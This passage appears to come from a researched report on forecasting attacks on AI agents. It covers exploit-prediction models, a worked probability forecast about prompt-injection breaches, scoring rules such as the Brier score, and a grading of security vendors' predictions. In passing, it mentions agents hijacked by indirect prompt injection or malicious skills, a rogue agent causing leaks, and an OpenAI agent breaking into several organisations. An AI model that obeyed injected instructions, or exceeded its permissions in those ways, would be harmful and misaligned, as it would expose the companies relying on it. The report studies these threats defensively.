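Jacobs and colleagues described the third version, released in 2023. It used 1,477 inputs for each vulnerability, including the vendor, the type of weakness, words in the description, published exploit code, mentions on Twitter and the vulnerability's age. Intrusion detection systems and decoy machines at four organisations supplied 6.4 million outcome records, each showing that a particular vulnerability was attacked on a particular day. XGBoost, a machine-learning method, then built a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier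 ones.

The researchers trained the model on data from the year to October 2022 and tested it on exploitation in December. The model gave 3.5% of vulnerabilities a probability of at least 36%. Attackers tried to exploit 78.5% of this group that month, and the group included 67.8% of all the vulnerabilities they tried to exploit. The model's Brier score was 0.0162. Assigning every vulnerability the overall rate of about 4% would have scored roughly 0.040.

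Empirical Security, which now maintains the model, reports continued improvement. According to its *Introducing EPSS v4*, catching about three-quarters of exploited vulnerabilities requires fixing 6% of all vulnerabilities with the fourth version, compared with 50.7% under the common rule of fixing everything with a severity score of 7 or more. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 scored 0.633 for ranking vulnerabilities, against 0.514 for its predecessor on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. Outsiders can't fully repeat the company's measurements because, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or code.

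An independent test of the fourth version gave less favorable results. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) looked at vulnerabilities 30 days after their publication, selected the 5% with the highest scores, and counted how many of those the US government added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days.

| Published | Later listed | Caught by EPSS | Caught by severity score |
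|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

The second row proves little because hundreds of vulnerabilities tied on severity, and breaking the ties differently could have given anything from 1 to 5. The test was also harder than the developers' own because it excluded vulnerabilities already on the government list and included only recent ones, which have less history to learn from. It is therefore the better guide to how well statistical prediction would work on a new kind of attack.

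EPSS already scores flaws in agent software if they have a catalogue number. To cover prompt injection, it would need a catalogue of things to score, such as agent products by version, and sensors inside those products that record injections. It would also need many confirmed cases. The third version's training data included 12,243 exploited vulnerabilities, whereas the public record contains very few thefts by indirect prompt injection. Without sensors, EPSS could not score prompt injection at all. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper on the first version, acknowledges that the model can make no predictions about exploits that nobody observed.

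Agent skills may be the best place to start. Registries list them individually, and security companies have already labelled thousands as malicious. A model could predict which new skills will turn out to be harmful, but not how many people will install them. It would need regular retraining because attackers change their methods. Even the third version of EPSS lost a little accuracy over two years.

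### A full forecast on one question

The share question can now be written in full: "Will Verizon's 2028 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, published by 31 December 2028, attribute at least 1% of confirmed breaches to prompt injection, direct or indirect, at any stage of the attack? The answer depends on the figure as printed, so '1%' counts but 'less than 1%' doesn't. If Verizon prints no such figure, or publishes no report, the answer is No."

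The 2026 edition covered incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. If Verizon keeps that timetable, the 2028 edition will cover November 2026 to October 2027. The question is therefore about attacks in those 12 months, and anything criminals learn to do in 2028 won't affect the answer.

The question resolves Yes only if Verizon has a category for prompt injection and the recorded share reaches 1%. A first estimate might be a 50% chance that the category exists and a 20% chance that the share reaches 1% if it does, which gives a forecast of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

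The 50% estimate is defensible. Verizon revises its categories, having added pretexting to its tracked entry methods in 2026, and it is following the subject, having written about a future with more agents. It has two more editions in which to add the category. If the chance of adding it is 30% in each, the chance that it exists by 2028 is 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 51%. A forecaster who thinks Verizon will wait for hundreds of cases might say 30%, and one who expects customers to demand the figure might say 70%.

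The 20% is harder to justify. In a dataset the size of the 2026 edition's, 1% is 226 breaches, or about 113 if Verizon rounds 0.5% up. If investigators recognise one case in four, at least 450 would have to occur within a year, and the public record so far contains almost none. Ordinary growth is unlikely to produce that many, but a single campaign against a widely used agent could. The theft of Drift's tokens exposed many companies at once in a similar way, and Verizon collects cases in bulk from large campaigns. Unless there is a specific reason to expect such a campaign, 5% seems more reasonable than 20%, and using it lowers the forecast to 2.5%.

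The second probability has to be conditional on the category existing. Verizon is more likely to create the category if it sees many cases, so the chance of reaching 1% is higher if the category exists than it is overall.

Suppose that in mid-2027 several incident response firms document a campaign that hijacked agents at dozens of companies. A forecaster might give such news a 60% chance of appearing if the answer is Yes and a 20% chance if it is No, which makes the news three times as likely under a Yes. If the forecast was 10% before the news, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

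| Chance of a category | Chance of reaching 1% if so | Forecast | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| 70% | 35% | 24.5% | 49% |

The choice of inputs changes the forecast much more than the news does. The second row fits the evidence best, so a forecaster should start at 2% or 3% and go to about 7% if the campaign appears. If October 2027 passes without such news, a forecast of 10% should fall to about 5%, because the same assumptions give that outcome a 40% chance if the answer is Yes and an 80% chance if it is No.

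Each piece of evidence should count only once. If three security companies publish reports on the same campaign and a forecaster triples the odds after each one, the probability rises from 10% to 75%.

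## Scoring forecasts and judging published predictions

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was good. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been sensible, since about one in ten such events should happen. A fair judgement needs many questions and a scoring rule that everyone accepts before the outcomes are known. Security companies' annual predictions are seldom tested this way, mainly because they rarely include probabilities.

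### The Brier score and a benchmark

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | From the 2 events that happened | From the 18 that didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on the two, 5% on the rest | 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 | 18 × 0.05² = 0.045 | 0.038 |
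| 10% on everything | 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 | 18 × 0.1² = 0.18 | 0.090 |
| 0% on everything | 2 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 50% on everything | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.250 |
| 100% on everything | 0 | 18 | 0.900 |

Someone who gives every one of these attacks a 0% chance scores 0.100, which looks good next to the 0.250 for always saying 50%. When events are rare, almost any low forecast gets a good score, so the score means little without a benchmark. The usual comparison divides the forecaster's score by the benchmark's and subtracts the result from 1. A benchmark that gives every attack a 10% chance scores 0.090, so the forecaster who said 40% and 5% improved on it by 1 − 0.03825/0.090, or about 57%.

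The judge should fix the benchmark in advance. A constant forecast of 10% is a slightly generous benchmark because it matches the share of events that came true, which nobody could have known beforehand. The choice hardly matters in this example, since a constant 5% would have scored 0.093 and a constant 20% 0.100. For attacks on agents, a natural benchmark is a forecast that next year's count will equal this year's.

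The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Someone who believes 10% but announces 30% to get attention adds 0.04 to their expected score. This penalty deters exaggeration only if someone scores the forecasts.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, which is a weakness for this subject. If an attack happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998, although the expected losses they imply differ by a factor of ten. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them better, at 4.6 and 6.9. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the attack happens. Forecasters of rare attacks could report both scores.

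### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If two of 20 possible attacks happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help a defender decide which attack to prepare for.

The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't), plus a term that depends only on how common the events are. That last term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 for every forecaster here. The constant 10% forecast has a calibration error of zero and a resolution of zero. The forecast of 40% and 5% has a resolution of 0.090, the highest possible here, and a calibration error of 0.038. Its remaining error comes entirely from overly cautious probabilities, since both events given 40% happened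 and none of the others did.

But this result isn't enough reason to tell that forecaster to be bolder. If 40% was the right probability for each event and the events were independent, both would still happen 16% of the time.

### Why a few rare events can't separate skill from luck

Suppose a forecaster with no knowledge picks two of the 20 questions at random, gives those 40% and gives the rest 5%. The chance of picking both events that come true is only 1 in 190, but picking just one gives a score of 0.073, which still beats the 0.090 benchmark. The chance of picking at least one is 37 in 190, or about 19%, so nearly one in five such forecasters would appear to have some skill.

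Many organisations publish predictions, which makes lucky successes easy to find. Government Technology's *The Top 26 Security Predictions for 2026 (Part 1)* is the first part of a roundup of 26 prediction reports. If 26 publishers guessed at random in this way, about five would beat the benchmark on average, and they would probably cite that result in their next report.

A single question provides even less evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 3% chance that Verizon's 2028 report will attribute at least 1% of breaches to prompt injection, and another gives 10%. If the answer is No, the evidence favours the 3% forecaster by a factor of 1.08 (0.97/0.90). About 40 independent questions like this would all have to resolve No for the evidence to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1. A single Yes would favour the 10% forecaster by 3.3 to 1.

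Three of the crowd forecasts described earlier gave probabilities of 35%, 1% and 4% to AI-enabled attacks that didn't happen, so their average Brier score is 0.041. Always forecasting 0% would have scored a perfect 0, but three No outcomes can't show that 0% was the wiser forecast.

Scoring more questions helps if they are reasonably independent. A forecaster could ask about different products, attack methods and quarters, and include some events with a reasonable chance of happening. Asking whether a web scan will find 100, 200 or 300 malicious pages adds less than three independent questions would, because one count settles all three.

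### What companies and analysts have predicted

Published predictions about attacks on agents are hard to score even in principle. In *Preparing for Threats to Come*, Greenberg (2025) presented Google Cloud's forecast for 2026, which called prompt injection a "critical and growing threat". Greenberg says the forecast extends trends that Google already sees and contains no "crystal ball" predictions. Google (2026) then published an outlook for 2027. Post Today (2026), a Thai news site, summarised the outlook's main warning as that attacks will become more complex, with AI automating them and hiding them better.

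The research firm Forrester tends to predict specific events. Professional Security lists Forrester's five predictions for 2027, none of which is about attackers targeting agents. The closest is a data breach after a company changes AI models to save money. For 2026, Forrester predicted that a company's own AI agents would cause a publicly disclosed breach and that employees would lose their jobs over it. Gartner, another research firm, predicted in October 2024 that by 2028 investigators would trace a quarter of enterprise breaches to abuse of AI agents by outside attackers or malicious insiders.

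The 2027 predictions from Kaspersky and TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business unit, are taken from press reports, while Manky described Fortinet's himself. None of the predictions in the table, as published or reported, includes a probability.

| Publisher and date | Prediction | Due | Can anyone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2024 | A quarter of enterprise breaches traced to abuse of AI agents | 2028 | Only after agreeing on a dataset and a definition of abuse |
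| Forrester, late 2025 | An agent deployment causes a public breach and dismissals | End of 2026 | Mostly, though employers may not explain dismissals |
| Google Cloud, 4 November 2025 | "Expect a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems" | End of 2026 | No, because "significant" has no threshold |
| Google Cloud, 11 November 2026 | More automated and better-hidden attacks using AI | End of 2027 | Not as reported, and it concerns AI as the attacker's tool |
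| Forrester, 2026 | A change of AI models to cut costs leads to a breach | End of 2027 | Yes, if the victim publishes the cause |
| TrendAI, late 2026 | "criminal markets will price compromised systems by their AI access" | End of 2027 | Partly, but one seller might or might not count |
| Fortinet, 24 November 2026 | An attacker who hijacks an agent can exploit its legitimate permissions | 2027 | No, because this describes a possibility |
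| Kaspersky, late 2026 | "Attacks conducted via AI agents will become commonplace" | End of 2027 | No, and it concerns AI as the attacker's tool |

The detailed version of Kaspersky's prediction, published in IT-Online, is about agents that carry out attacks and lower the skill an attacker needs. The summary was ambiguous because it referred to attacks "involving" agents. Kaspersky also reported more than 92,000 attacks by May 2026 in which malware posed as popular AI products. Those are conventional attacks that use AI as bait, but a careless reader could mistake them for attacks on agents.

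According to IT-Online, TrendAI also expects the theft of AI computing time to overtake cryptocurrency mining as the most common way to profit from a hacked cloud account. This second prediction would be easier to settle because a cloud provider or an incident response firm could publish counts of both. But Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports the claim as "could overtake", which would not be wrong even if it never happened. A grader would need to quote the verb from TrendAI's original prediction.

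Some evidence supports the trend. Google's threat analysts and Mandiant reported in November 2026 that Mandiant had handled several such thefts that year, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. In some cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. That figure shows how large the worst cases were, but TrendAI's prediction is about which crime is more common. Most of these thefts would also count as conventional attacks.

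Gartner's prediction has a number and a date, but scoring it also requires knowing which set of breaches the percentage refers to. A quarter of the breaches in Verizon's chart of action categories would be more than 5,600. If only prompt injection counts, reaching a quarter looks extremely unlikely, since even a 1% share seems improbable. A broad definition could include any breach involving a stolen agent token, a malicious skill or a dishonest employee who asks an agent to find files. As agents spread, the prediction could come true mainly because investigators start labeling ordinary breaches as agent-related.

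### Grading the predictions for 2026

Google's "significant rise" is true, doubtful or false depending on what a reader takes it to mean.

| Possible reading | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% more malicious injections on public web pages | Google's own scans found 32% more over three months | Yes, if the unpublished counts were large enough |
| At least twice as many malicious agent skills | ESET's count rose from about 600 to over 3,000 between March and May | Yes, though ESET also scanned far more skills |
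| At least ten confirmed thefts from companies by prompt injection | Almost none on the public record | No |

None of these readings fits Google's words very well, because a poisoned web page is rarely "targeted" and many of the people who install skills aren't companies. The introduction to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026) says attacks are evolving toward indirect prompt injection and compromised AI supply chains. The introduction gives no count, and the report combines observations from the field with Mandiant's own tests of clients' systems. Mandiant also belongs to Google, so it is poorly placed to judge Google's forecast.

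Other companies' predictions for 2026 have similar problems. Trend Micro (2025) announced in November 2025 that the coming year would bring the "true industrialization of cybercrime". The full report, *The AI-fication of Cyberthreats*, predicted that compromised agents would become "operational attack vectors", and the company's *Key Takeaways for Business Leaders* said that AI would become "a new point of compromise". Both of these statements were arguably already true, because the full report mentions a malicious tool server from 2025.

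The report also predicted "minor incidents" in which attackers upload AI models containing hidden malicious code. This prediction is more modest and more useful than the headline, but Trend Micro had already seen such uploads. The report added that attackers would "only" need time before they registered software packages under names that AI coding tools tend to invent, but it gave no deadline, so that prediction can't be proved wrong.

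Fortinet warned that attacks in 2026 "may be executed" by autonomous AI, according to BusinessWorld's *Autonomous AI systems to drive cyberattacks in 2026 says Fortinet report* (2025). Techzine's *6 predictions for the AI economy* published Palo Alto Networks' view that insider threats "can take the form of a rogue AI agent". The boldest of these predictions, from a survey of companies in Digital IT News' *2026 Security Predictions*, was that the first major "memory exhaustion attack" on AI systems would occur in the second quarter of 2026. It gave a date and a specific method but didn't define "major".

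| Prediction for 2026 | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google: significant rise in targeted attacks on company AI | More attempts, few confirmed victims | Too vague |
| Trend Micro: compromised agents become attack vectors | Attackers used stolen tokens, packages and skills | Too vague, though the direction was right |
| Trend Micro: minor incidents with malicious models | Attackers were already uploading them in 2025 | A safe prediction that earns little credit |
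| Forrester: an agent causes a public breach and dismissals | An OpenAI agent broke into several organisations, but it is debatable whether that was a deployment | Breach arguable, dismissals unconfirmed |
| Fortinet: autonomous AI may carry out attacks | Several intrusions with little human involvement | Cannot fail as worded |
| Palo Alto Networks: rogue agents can be insider threats | Agents have caused leaks without an attacker | Cannot fail as worded |
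| Survey: first major memory exhaustion attack by June | None of the incident reports discussed earlier describes one | Probably wrong |

The most exact prediction probably failed, but its author was not necessarily a worse forecaster than the others, who worded their predictions so that none could fail.

Predictions about AI as a tool seem to have done better than those about AI as a target. Corey Thuen, who runs the security company Gravwell, said in IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* that the forecasts of "supercharged attacks" and social engineering had come true. On AI as a target, the clearest published verdict is still Proofpoint's remark that attackers had pivoted less than many security leaders anticipated. Proofpoint didn't name those leaders or cite their forecasts, so its remark can't be treated as a score.

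A prediction's publication date also matters. Forrester's list of the top threats for 2026 already discusses attacks from that year. The list may be useful to a defender, but counting it as a forecast for the whole year would give Forrester credit for hindsight.

### Companies that mark their own work

TrendAI and Fortinet both reviewed their 2026 predictions when they published their predictions for 2027. Few others seem to do this, and they deserve some credit for it. But each company chose which of its own predictions to review and decided whether they had come true.

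TrendAI says it reviewed how its "core" projections held up, but its announcement doesn't identify any hits or misses. A company can make its record look better by deciding afterwards which projections were core. Suppose a company made ten projections, of which six came true, two failed and two are "still emerging". Its success rate is 60% if it counts all ten, 75% if it leaves out the emerging ones, and 100% if it counts as core only five that came true.

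TrendAI also relies largely on its own research for evidence. Voice&Data reproduces a table from the 2027 forecast that puts seven findings from 2026 beside their implications for 2027. Two are counts of exposed systems, one is a demonstrated flaw in Docker Desktop, and one is a security fix that someone bypassed. Only three concern what attackers did: the abuse of AI services in decoy systems, the theft of configuration files, and the spread of malicious skills. An exposed server is an opportunity for attack, so TrendAI would need to count attacks on such servers to show that its forecast is coming true.

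Fortinet says its review separates what researchers have demonstrated from what criminals are using (Primicias, *Predicciones de FortiGuard Labs de Fortinet*, 2026). Fortinet is right to separate these, and an outside grader would want to as well. DQ Channels' *Fortinet cybersecurity prediction warns of AI agents and trusted access threats* reports that Fortinet also distinguishes what criminal sellers advertise from what works.

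Manky judges Fortinet's predictions much more loosely. He says that Fortinet expected automation and specialisation to make criminals more efficient and that developments in 2026 "support that assessment", but nearly any year of cybercrime would support it. He names no missed predictions, though a strict grader would mark one of Fortinet's warnings as unconfirmed. Fortinet had warned of AI that could break in, steal data and deploy ransomware without human oversight, and Manky now writes that progress on separate tasks "does not yet establish" that fully autonomous attacks work reliably in unfamiliar environments.

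He could have cited evidence on the other side. According to NTN24's summary, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system that found and exploited software flaws with no human involved, along with data stolen from its victims. A proper review would weigh the evidence on both sides and define what would have counted as a failed prediction.

According to SecurityBrief Asia, Fortinet also said in its 2026 report that it expected "increasingly sophisticated" supply-chain attacks on AI systems by 2027. The LiteLLM compromise and the malicious skills are broadly consistent with that forecast, but no one can score it unless Fortinet says how it measures sophistication.

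Kara Sprague, chief executive of the security company HackerOne, told IT Brew that "we also missed, perhaps naively" how hard it would be to secure agents. Her warning had been too weak, which is an easy mistake for someone in the security business to admit. Kaspersky's Vladislav Tushkanov said that exact predictions even a year ahead had become "nearly impossible", but his company still published seven for 2027. Great uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range or a probability near the base rate, neither of which requires knowing exactly what will happen.

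### Why warnings run ahead of events

Companies that sell a defence gain when customers worry about the attack, so a company's published predictions are likely to lean toward threats that its products address. The press report of Kaspersky's predictions moves directly from them to three products newly available in the cloud. A TrendAI executive told South African organisations that those who took the forecast seriously would spend 2027 defending themselves, while others would be catching up. Such predictions can still be correct, and security companies do see attacks that nobody else can.

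Wrong warnings also do the publisher very little harm. Suppose a company's reputation suffers harm M if it fails to warn of an attack that happens, and harm F if it warns of one that doesn't. The company gains from warning whenever the probability of an attack is above F/(F + M). If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, that threshold is 1%. The company could then publish 100 warnings, each with a 1% chance of coming true, without acting against its own interest. Readers who took "will" in those warnings to mean "probably" would be badly misled.

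The trade press can strengthen this incentive. Government Technology gives awards for the best prediction reports in its annual roundup. Judges who give awards before the year ends can reward detail, originality and presentation, but not accuracy.

Research on attacks has its own bias, because a successful attack on a famous product is easier to publish than 50 failed attempts. If one in 20 attempts works and researchers publish only the successes, readers see a 100% success rate. Large competitions and developers' test results reduce this problem by reporting failures as well. Proofpoint acknowledged that most reporting on prompt injection had come from research and speculation about what attackers might do. It also said its research colleagues widely believed that real attacks were "only a matter of time". Like Trend Micro's remark about invented package names, that prediction can't turn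 out wrong because it sets no deadline.

People can also prevent what a forecast predicts by acting on it. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that 4% of 1,000 companies will lose money through a hijacked agent if they do nothing. Half of them respond by restricting their agents, which cuts their risk to 1%. The expected number of victims falls from 40 to 25, or 2.5%, so the forecast looks too high even though it was right for the companies that did nothing.

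When a predicted attack doesn't happen, forecasters can excuse a failed forecast by claiming that their warning prevented the attack. That claim can be tested if someone records which companies acted on the warning. If those that did nothing also suffered no attacks, the warning probably didn't prevent anything. A forecaster can avoid much of the dispute by stating two probabilities in advance, one for companies that restrict their agents and one for those that don't.

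Poor records can have the opposite effect, making forecasters look too alarmist when they were right. If nobody recognises a successful injection, forecasters who predicted it get no credit. Thuen complained that AI providers don't supply the logs and prompts that would show what an agent did.

### When a low probability is worth a warning

Companies that issue warnings can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that defenders need time to restrict agents and may act too late if they wait until an attack is likely. Warning people about an attack that probably won't happen can therefore make sense.

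The cost-loss rule shows when. If protection costs C and would avoid a loss of L, it pays for itself on average when p × L is greater than C. So a company should act when

p > C/L

where p is the probability of the loss without protection, over the same period that the cost covers. The figures in this example are invented.

| Company | Cost of restricting its agents | Loss avoided | Acts when p exceeds | Decision at p = 3% |
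|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank whose agents make payments | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% | Act |
| A shop whose agent answers customers' questions | $20,000 | $100,000 | 20% | Don't act |

Both companies put the probability at 3%, and both decide correctly. The bank spends the money even though it believes there is a 97% chance that nothing will happen. Advice to prepare for an attack is therefore a separate claim from a prediction that one will probably happen. The advice depends on costs and losses, and a Brier score can test only the prediction.

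The loss avoided is usually smaller than the whole loss. If the restrictions stop only 60% of attacks, the bank avoids $600,000 instead of $1 million, its threshold rises to 3.3%, and a 3% risk no longer justifies the cost. A fixed budget can also rule out a measure that passes the cost-loss test. Restrictions that stopped every attack would save the bank $30,000 on average (3% of $1 million). Suppose stronger logins at the same price would prevent a $500,000 loss that has a 10% chance of happening, saving $50,000 on average. If the bank has only $20,000 to spend, it should buy the logins.

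A publisher who wants to warn early can state the low probability and explain who should act on it. Inflating the probability to get attention harms the companies that believe it, because they will compare the cost of protection with the wrong expected loss. If a vendor thinks the risk of a $100,000 loss is 3% but says 30%, a shop that believes the vendor will spend $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $3,000.
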